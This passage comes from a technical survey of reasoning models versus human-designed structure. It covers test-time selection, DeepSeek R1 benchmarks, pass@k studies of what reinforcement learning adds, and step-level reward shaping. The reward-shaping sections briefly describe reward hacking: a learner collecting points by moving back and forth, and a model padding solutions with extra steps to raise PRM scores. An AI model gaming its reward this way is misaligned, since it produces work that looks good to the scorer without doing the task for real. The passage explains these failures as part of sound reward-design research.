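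When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. OpenAI's engineers had built something similar into o1-ioi, which compared the outputs of many candidate programs on generated inputs. o3 had learned when to use this kind of check.

Other developers went back to using selection procedures with reasoning models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used GenCluster, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, much as o1-ioi did. With this method, OpenAI's openly released reasoning model gpt-oss-120b reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combined reinforcement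 learning with GenCorrect, a designed loop that repeatedly refines the model's solutions, and tested the result on the 2025 and 2026 problems.

By contrast, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said in a statement quoted by Willison that the company's reasoning system chose its own submissions at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Its first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the last on the ninth submission. However, two different models had generated the solutions. Hand-written selection still works on reasoning models, but it seems to matter most to teams whose model is not quite strong enough without it.

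### Majority voting with as many tokens as R1

Reasoning models write much more than the models they replaced, so they might score higher simply because they use more computation. DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, using 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over sixteen answers barely improved GPT-4o's score, even though sixteen answers would take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used.

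Similarly, on AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. Voting also raised R1's score to 86.7%, and at least one of its 64 answers was right for 90.0% of the problems. DeepSeek therefore describes voting and tree search as possible complements to long reasoning.

DeepSeek's explanation is that the samples in a vote are independent. If one attempt goes wrong, the next starts over and may repeat the mistake, whereas a model that reasons at length can notice the mistake and build on its earlier work. This explanation is convincing, though limited, and it rules out the idea that any 9,000 tokens are equally useful.

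But voting is the least structured of the hand-structured methods. It doesn't split the problem, grade steps or search, and it is a poor choice for a model that is right 9% of the time, because the right answer will usually lose the vote. DeepSeek's equal-token comparison did not include least-to-most prompting or Tree of Thoughts, which, unlike voting, let later work build on earlier work. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against repeated sampling than against decomposition. An equal number of tokens also doesn't mean equal computation, because a larger model uses more computation per token and the token count leaves out the computation used to train R1.

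### The same base model with and without reasoning training

GPT-4o and R1 also have different base models. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model, avoids this problem. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and the Codeforces ratings come from DeepSeek's own tests.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
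| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 74.6% | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.9% | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 759 | 1134 | 2029 |

On AIME, R1 scores 70.5 points higher than GPT-4o but only 40.6 points higher than V3. About 30 points of R1's lead over GPT-4o are therefore the difference between GPT-4o and V3, neither of which had reasoning training. Other comparisons between a reasoning model and an older model with a clever prompt, including the one with Medprompt, may overstate the benefit of reasoning training in the same way.

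The remaining 40 points are still a very large effect, and leaked test problems are unlikely to explain it. On AIME 2025, which came out after R1 was trained, V3 solved an average of 3.3 of the 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3. DeepSeek's table doesn't include a score for V3 with voting, search or a prompt that splits the problem into parts, which would have been the fairest comparison with R1.

Even this comparison cannot separate the effect of better reasoning from that of longer reasoning, because the training changed both. R1 generates fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The extra length probably helps in itself. When Nori and colleagues told o1-preview to answer as fast as possible because of an emergency, it reasoned for less time and tended to score lower than when they told it to take as long as it needed. Separating the two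 effects would require cutting R1 off after a few hundred tokens, or making V3 continue a single line of reasoning for several thousand.

### Prompting models that already reason

The harm from solved examples in Nori and colleagues' tests might be specific to o1-preview or to medical questions. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They argue that examples written by people help a model reason but also distract it, because it has to imitate an unfamiliar style and format. In their account, models need less help as they improve, so the distraction starts to outweigh the benefit.

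The group tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, which is tuned for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The table gives each model's best score with 1 to 16 examples, drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems or from the model's own correct solutions. For the model's own solutions, the table covers only those it wrote after "Let's think step by step".

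| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from GSM8K | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral fits the argument well, since human-written examples lowered its score by almost ten points. For Qwen, the paper's text reports a score of at most 83.4% with such examples, but its results table shows 87.6%, so the loss was about one point instead of five. Llama gained 13 points from the examples. The paper predicts that models will eventually do better with the problem alone than with an added phrase such as "Let's think step by step", but that phrase still helped all three models.

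Some apparent reasoning failures in this study were formatting failures. With one example and a rule that accepted answers only in GSM8K's format, Qwen scored 3.0%. When a second prompt extracted the answers from the same solutions, the score rose to 86.9%. A comparison of prompts can therefore be badly misleading if one of them also teaches the model the format the checker expects.

None of the three is a reasoning model like o1, so the study provides little direct evidence about o1 or R1. It does suggest that the effect began earlier, when developers started including many step-by-step solutions in ordinary training.

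Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects in a broader test. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with and without this instruction on 1,462 human-written multiple-choice questions about long online discussions, such as where in a chain of replies the argument changed direction. The average score rose from 46.0% to 48.4% with the instruction, but the effect ranged from a gain of 15.5 points for GLM-5 to a loss of 9.2 for Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points, GPT-5 gained 2.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9. A gain as large as Gemini's would be surprising if the model was already reasoning at length before it answered, so some of these differences may come from how each model was set up.

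In the same study, human structure helped a strong model. On a subset of 510 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.1% with the step-by-step instruction. Showing it which part of the discussion mattered raised its score to 66.7%, giving it the correct judgment of each relevant comment raised it to 81.4%, and doing both raised it to 98.6%. People had by then done most of the reasoning, as when Zhou and colleagues wrote out decompositions for GSM8K. But on this task, which is unlike mathematics or programming, a 2026 model could combine the intermediate answers almost perfectly and still struggled to produce them.

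### Reruns of the Game of 24

Most reruns of the Game of 24 compare hand-built searches with one another rather than with reasoning models, though the game would seem a natural place for that comparison because Tree of Thoughts became known for its results there. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a success rate of 100% for a method that searches forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, and 93.7% for another method, Forest of Thought. The original Tree of Thoughts had reached 74%, so people can evidently keep improving a search for a game whose structure they understand completely.

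*StyleBench* (2025) includes a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, in a case study of a single puzzle, which was to make 24 from the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10. The model gave no answer with four of five prompting styles, including chain of thought and tree of thoughts. One puzzle is weak evidence, and the grading was also faulty. "No solution" was counted as correct, which gave the smallest model an 80% success rate, even though (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24.

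R1's score on Game of 24 puzzles would be hard to interpret even in a better-run test, because DeepSeek used these puzzles in its reinforcement learning. A high score could reflect practice at this game.

### A million moves without an error

The best recent result for splitting a task in a fixed, human-designed way comes from a puzzle that is long rather than difficult. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites tests from the same year in which leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

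Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk puzzle without errors. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each call to the model handles a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call.

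The system asks for each move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its errors give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of completing s moves is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power s. If the model makes one error per thousand moves, then without voting it would make about a thousand errors in the full puzzle and have practically no chance of finishing. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead, as Meyerson and colleagues did, raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

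Besides making each part easier, decomposition makes voting more practical. Voting needs identical answers, and two long sequences of moves are much less likely to match exactly than two single moves. In the group's analysis, the computation needed for a reliable solution therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call. Splitting the task into single moves lets voting correct errors with little computation.

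The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some were correlated, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. Discarding these answers helped mainly by removing some of the errors that the model tended to repeat on the same move.

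MAKER does better than a reasoning model when its million short answers are compared with one long answer, but a reasoning model could have written the short answers too. In the group's measurements of single moves, the reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the proprietary models, and they chose gpt-4.1-mini because it was much cheaper overall. The group also gave the model the strategy and defined the steps. They say the experiment tests execution, not the insight needed to find a plan, and acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. The result therefore does not show that a weak model with good structure beats a reasoning model in general.

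Meyerson and colleagues show that a capable model's small error rate can ruin a long task, and that splitting the task into fixed steps and using voting can prevent this when the steps are known in advance. They also describe early experiments in which the model itself proposes and votes on the split, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open which important problems can be broken into steps this small, and whether anyone could find the right steps at a reasonable cost.

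## What training on final answers adds to the base model

People wrote the strategy and steps that MAKER used, but not those that R1-Zero used. However, R1-Zero's base model was trained on a vast amount of human mathematics, and training on final answers may only have made it use methods from that text more often. If so, people still supplied much of the structure, through the pre-training data instead of a prompt or a search program. If outcome rewards can also produce strategies that the base model lacked, the new methods depend less on human structure.

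### The pass@k test

A rise in single-try accuracy fits both explanations, so researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems solved within k tries, with k in the hundreds or thousands. On a two-problem test, for example, the base model might solve one problem 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
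|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

Training has more than quadrupled single-try accuracy, but the base model does better when both models get eleven or more tries. If training had instead taught the model to solve a problem that the base model never solves, the trained model would stay ahead on that problem no matter how many tries both got.

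It is hard to show by sampling that a model never solves a problem, though. A model that fails 128 times in a row might still have a success rate as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The chance of at least one lucky guess also rises with the number of samples, k.

### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model. The trained models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

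The group also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Some of the decline in the last column may come from repeating the training problems. With 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times. After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but only 3 on new ones, so the model was probably memorising. The decline might have been smaller with a larger training set.

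On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the successful solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model got right less than 5% of the time.

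People who read the solutions can also miss errors. The group prints as correct a base-model solution to an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The equation was right, so the example still suggests that the base model could work out how to solve the problem.

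In the same solution, the model first gets a negative number of residents, rejects this as impossible and starts again. It had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's base model may therefore also have stopped to re-evaluate sometimes, and training may have made this much more common.

These results are good evidence that short training runs on familiar kinds of problem mostly make a model's existing solutions more likely. Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model limits what current training of this kind can achieve. But their runs lasted at most 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model.

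### Longer training on less familiar tasks

The 2025 ProRL paper argued that base models catch up only in areas they already know well, and that longer training can extend a model's abilities elsewhere. Its training recipe uses GRPO with changes meant to keep a long run from narrowing the model's answers too early. One of these changes, also used in training R1-Zero, is to update the reference copy regularly.

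*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested ProRL's models with 1,024 to 16,384 tries per question. Four of ProRL's developers took part. ProRL had started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate R1, so the comparison shows what outcome rewards add to a distilled model, which may differ from what they add to a base model.

Of 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which fits the developers' argument. On a few puzzle tasks, the first version of ProRL kept its lead even at the largest k.

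On other tasks, training mainly made the model more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, it raised single-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the base and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one try, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 tries, the base model scored higher, at 40% compared with 30%.

Luck could explain some of the losses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model whose wrong answers vary widely will sometimes produce the right one by chance in 8,192 tries. ProRL's training made the answers much less varied, which would make such lucky answers less common. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes can affect counts at this scale.

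The losses were also smaller in larger models. Two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models lost 23 questions each, while one gained 8 and the other 16. Their developers used different recipes and starting models, so size may not explain the smaller losses. Still, ProRL's large net loss may not be typical.

### Controlling what the model has already seen

Nobody outside the companies that built these models knows exactly what was in the pre-training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the numbers of different animals in a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it.

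The models had 100 million parameters and were first trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The group then ran reinforcement learning on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A program counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so it excluded the lucky guesses that complicate the other studies.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems were just beyond the pre-training range. The base model solved those training problems occasionally, so it had some successes to learn from, but it had almost none when the training problems were much harder.

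This could explain why the earlier results differ. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, while ProRL's gains were mostly on puzzles that were probably less familiar to the base model.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pre-training data made up of the simplest problems from a second setting, which had different objects but the same underlying arithmetic. Half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. The model did not learn to solve problems in that setting when the share was 0% or 0.1%. At 1%, it learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations.

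The group also tested mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower selection. Here the selection was worked problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

Differences in mid-training may explain why Qwen models tend to gain more from reinforcement learning than Llama models. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which Llama models caught up after mid-training on structured reasoning. Many of the experiments in this dispute rely on Qwen models, so their results may partly reflect how Alibaba trained those models beforehand.

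This study is the best controlled of those discussed here, but its models are thousands of times smaller than R1. Its harder problems also only require more of the same operations, so the gains in pass@128 show that a model can learn to apply a familiar procedure for more steps, but do not show that it can invent a new one.

### Reliable steps and combined skills

A model can start solving long problems just by making fewer mistakes at each step. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% accuracy per step, it solves the problem 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in invented algebra systems. After training, the models succeeded at least one time in eight on 22.6% of the longer problems they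 had previously failed in all 128 tries.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. Yue and colleagues might call it better use of an old one, since a model with a 0.24% success rate will eventually succeed if it is sampled enough times. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. A solution that takes 400 tries to find is practically useless to someone with a limited budget, but whether the base model could already find it matters for deciding where the strategy came from.

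Despite the gains, the Llama and Gemma models had become noticeably worse at some previously mastered operations after only 100 training steps, while Qwen mostly had not.

Wang and colleagues' longer problems repeat the kind of operation the models had practised, but combining different skills seems harder. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

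Training on combined problems works better than training on separate ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems made by linking two others improved on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% on these chains, compared with 46.4% after training on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improves both.

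### Choosing between strategies

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether reinforcement learning selects strategies or creates them. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B problems in an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

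Working forwards is better for finding a result, and working backwards for finding a starting number. For example, suppose someone adds 3 to an unknown number, multiplies by 4 and gets 20. Working forwards gives the equation 4(x + 3) = 20, which still has to be solved. Working backwards gives 20 ÷ 4 = 5 and then 5 − 3 = 2.

The group fine-tuned copies of the model on worked examples that used only one strategy or a random mix of both. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only right answers. The table gives single-try accuracy on longer problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

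| Strategies in the examples | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that had seen both strategies learned within about 40 steps which one to use for each kind of problem. The other two never developed the missing strategy, although it would have earned them much more reward. In this experiment, outcome rewards selected and improved strategies that people had supplied but did not create new ones.

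Krishnamurthy and colleagues found something similar when they linked several problems together. With reinforcement learning, the model went from solving two-part chains to solving chains of three to five parts, but only if its worked examples had included two-part chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could solve the individual parts. The researchers note that this conflicts with a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

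This answers the question only for a small model trained for 500 to 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning on a single strategy may also have made the model very unlikely to try any other, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing new to reward. The group thinks the most important open question may be how training could move beyond existing strategies.

### DeepSeek's smaller models

DeepSeek tested larger models for longer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the models in its failed early runs, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and DeepSeek concludes that this kind of training depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

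DeepSeek also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, so size can't be the whole explanation. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Qwen2-Math's specialised mathematical training probably helped, though DeepSeek does not say how long it trained the models that failed.

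Alibaba released Qwen2-Math in August 2024, a month before o1, so the base model cannot have been trained on the outputs of o1 or its successors, as DeepSeek's own base model may have been. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce a large gain without earlier exposure to o1-style reasoning. It does not control for ordinary worked solutions, which Qwen2-Math's training data surely included in large numbers.

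DeepSeek's comparison also doesn't show that the gain involved new strategies. It compares the trained model with the instruction-tuned version instead of the base model, and reports only average accuracy. Yue and colleagues tested a base model of the same size from the next generation of Qwen, and it could already solve 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with enough tries. Training could therefore produce a score well above 22.3% just by making the model more likely to give correct solutions it can already find.

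### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, using Qwen2.5-32B for both. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model, which was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with R1 and had no reinforcement learning, scored 72.6% and 57.2%.

The two models were the same size and started from the same base model, so neither factor can explain the gap. A model with 32 billion parameters can evidently use better strategies than it found through its own training. But the distilled model also benefited from all the data and computation that DeepSeek had used to train R1, so the comparison does not hold either fixed. R1-Zero had reached 77.9% after a similar number of steps from a base model about twenty times larger, which suggests that the larger model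 was a much better starting point for reinforcement learning.

Distillation also does well when the model gets many tries at each problem, where reinforcement learning often doesn't. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of tries they tested. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one try (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 tries (66.9% to 55.2%). The base model scored 63.2% with 256 tries.

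A small amount of teaching may let reinforcement learning use problems that the model never solves on its own. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 tries. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems, then continued with reinforcement learning.

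Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also chose the reinforcement learning problems differently, so the teacher's solutions may not explain the whole gain. They prompted the teacher to reflect on its work, explore several approaches and check that its reasoning was coherent, so people had again chosen some of the habits that reinforcement learning then strengthened.

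## Step-level rewards within reinforcement learning since 2025

Under an outcome reward, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. When it does solve one, it learns only that the whole solution worked. Since 2025, researchers have tried to address both limitations by adding step-level rewards to the kind of training that produced R1. Older theory partly explains when such rewards should help and how they can backfire.

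### Credit assignment

The credit-assignment problem is to work out which steps deserve credit for a result. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares it to finding out which of a hundred manufacturing steps ruined a semiconductor wafer that failed its final test. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones within that solution. Useful steps should still be reinforced more in the long run, because they appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, but this may take very many samples.

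In Emadi's mathematical model, the effect of a step on the final result fades by a constant factor with each later step. The number of samples needed to judge a step therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In one example with 10,000 samples, outcomes can be used to judge roughly the last 47 steps if the factor is 0.85, and the last 72 if it is 0.90. Sampling more solutions from the same starting point helps only up to a limit, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

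The analysis covers data from a fixed policy (the rule by which a system chooses its next step), whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy and collecting new data. R1-Zero learned to write thousands of tokens of reasoning from rewards for final answers, so a strong base model can evidently learn this way on mathematics problems it can sometimes solve.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

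Rewarding progress towards a goal, as well as reaching it, can teach the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can collect points forever by going back and forth. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, a learning program rode a bicycle in circles around its starting point.

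Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this with potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and adds a reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A move back then subtracts exactly the bonus that the move forward added.

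The same formula works for a written solution if the potential is the chance of reaching the right answer. The table shows two three-step solutions to a problem that a model solves a quarter of the time. The final reward is 1 for a right answer, and γ = 1.

| | Right solution: potential | Reward | Wrong solution: potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | | 0.25 | |
| After step 1 | 0.60 | +0.35 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
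| After step 2 | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| After step 3 (the answer) | 0 | 1 − 0.90 = +0.10 | 0 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Total | | +0.75 | | −0.25 |

The potentials in the middle cancel, so the total for any solution is its final reward minus 0.25. Shaping therefore can't change which solutions are best, but it does change when the model gets the information. Most of the penalty for the wrong solution now falls on its first step, where the mistake was. The cancellation requires the potential to be zero at the end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out for tasks of finite length.

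Ng and colleagues also proved that other kinds of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the task. Raw PRM scores are one such reward. If a PRM gives 0.9 to every sound step and training adds up the scores, the model can increase its reward by writing extra steps, much as the bicycle did by riding back and forth.

The guarantee covers the best possible policy, but a real training run may stop well short of it. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard proof doesn't directly apply if the potential changes during training, as it does when the potential estimates the model's own chance of success. A 2012 result cited in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time, so a changing potential calls for care but doesn't necessarily void the guarantee.

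### When outcomes are almost as informative as step labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome data contain inherently less information than step-level data. They start with n recorded solutions, each with only its total reward, and fit a reward model whose step rewards add up to those totals as closely as possible. For a new policy, the error in the expected reward that this model predicts is, up to a constant, at most

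H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given action in a given state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

According to this bound, a tenfold increase in the number of steps requires about 1,000 times as much data for the same accuracy, if C stays the same. That is a large increase, but the growth is polynomial, and many researchers had expected it to be exponential.

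An overestimate for one step can cancel an underestimate for another, so a model can fit the totals despite errors in individual steps. The proof limits these errors by relying on different solutions that pass through the same state. If the errors before that state varied between routes, some totals would be wrong, so a model that fits the totals well can't have large errors of this kind.

The theorem assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one and that the data cover whatever the new policy will do. The coverage assumption is hard to meet for language models because, when each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, and two solutions that differ by a word never reach the same state again. In analysing a method for training on human preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their condition then essentially requires coverage of whole solutions. If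 a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution, and C is at least that large.

The theorem shows that step labels have no large inherent advantage when different routes lead to the same states, but this doesn't establish that outcome rewards are enough for language models. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds the two kinds of reward nearly equivalent when a system collects its own data, but it constructs problems in which outcome rewards require exponentially more data. Emadi places his model outside the range of Jia and colleagues' result because C grows exponentially in it.

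Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step's advantage, the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it, preserves the best policy. In text, where a step fully determines the next state, this is potential-based shaping, calculated as in the table above. Using the chance of success itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate that chance, so a developer who wants to preserve the best policy should reward the change from one label to the next.

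### Step rewards in small models

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared outcome and step-level rewards directly in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO, using the same settings and 580 updates for each reward. The outcome reward checked the final number. The step-level reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

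| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No training, direct answers | 33.13% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% step-level, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| 50% step-level, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 90% step-level, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| Step-level only | 63.73% |

A gain of ten points from the same number of updates is large, but the step-level reward also used more information, because it relied on a full written solution to every problem. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so even the "step-level only" reward partly checked the outcome. The experiment is best read as evidence that reference solutions help a weak model, but many training problems don't have them.

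The reasoning itself apparently got worse after step-level training. The paper's abstract reports more valid steps, but its results table shows the opposite. On 45 test problems, 22% of the step-level model's chains of thought were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% before training. The step-level model's chains were also furthest from the reference length, and a GPT-4o judge often found contradictions in them. A model trained on a mix of 90% step-level and 10% outcome reward reached 60%. These figures are rough because the test set was so small, but they suggest that rewarding steps may not produce sound reasoning.

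### Using a PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only when the answer checker provides no information. When some solutions to a problem are right and others wrong, it applies ordinary GRPO. When all are wrong, it uses PRM scores to compare them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

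For each step of a failed solution, VeriGate adds up the PRM scores from that step to the end. It then subtracts the mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation, both calculated over all steps of all the solutions to the problem. The sum is meant to credit a step for what it leads to, but it also favours early steps because their sums include more scores. If a PRM gives each of three steps 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the first step looks good and the last looks bad. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums together does not affect training. This rules out one form of reward hacking, but the proof does not cover uneven distortions like this one.

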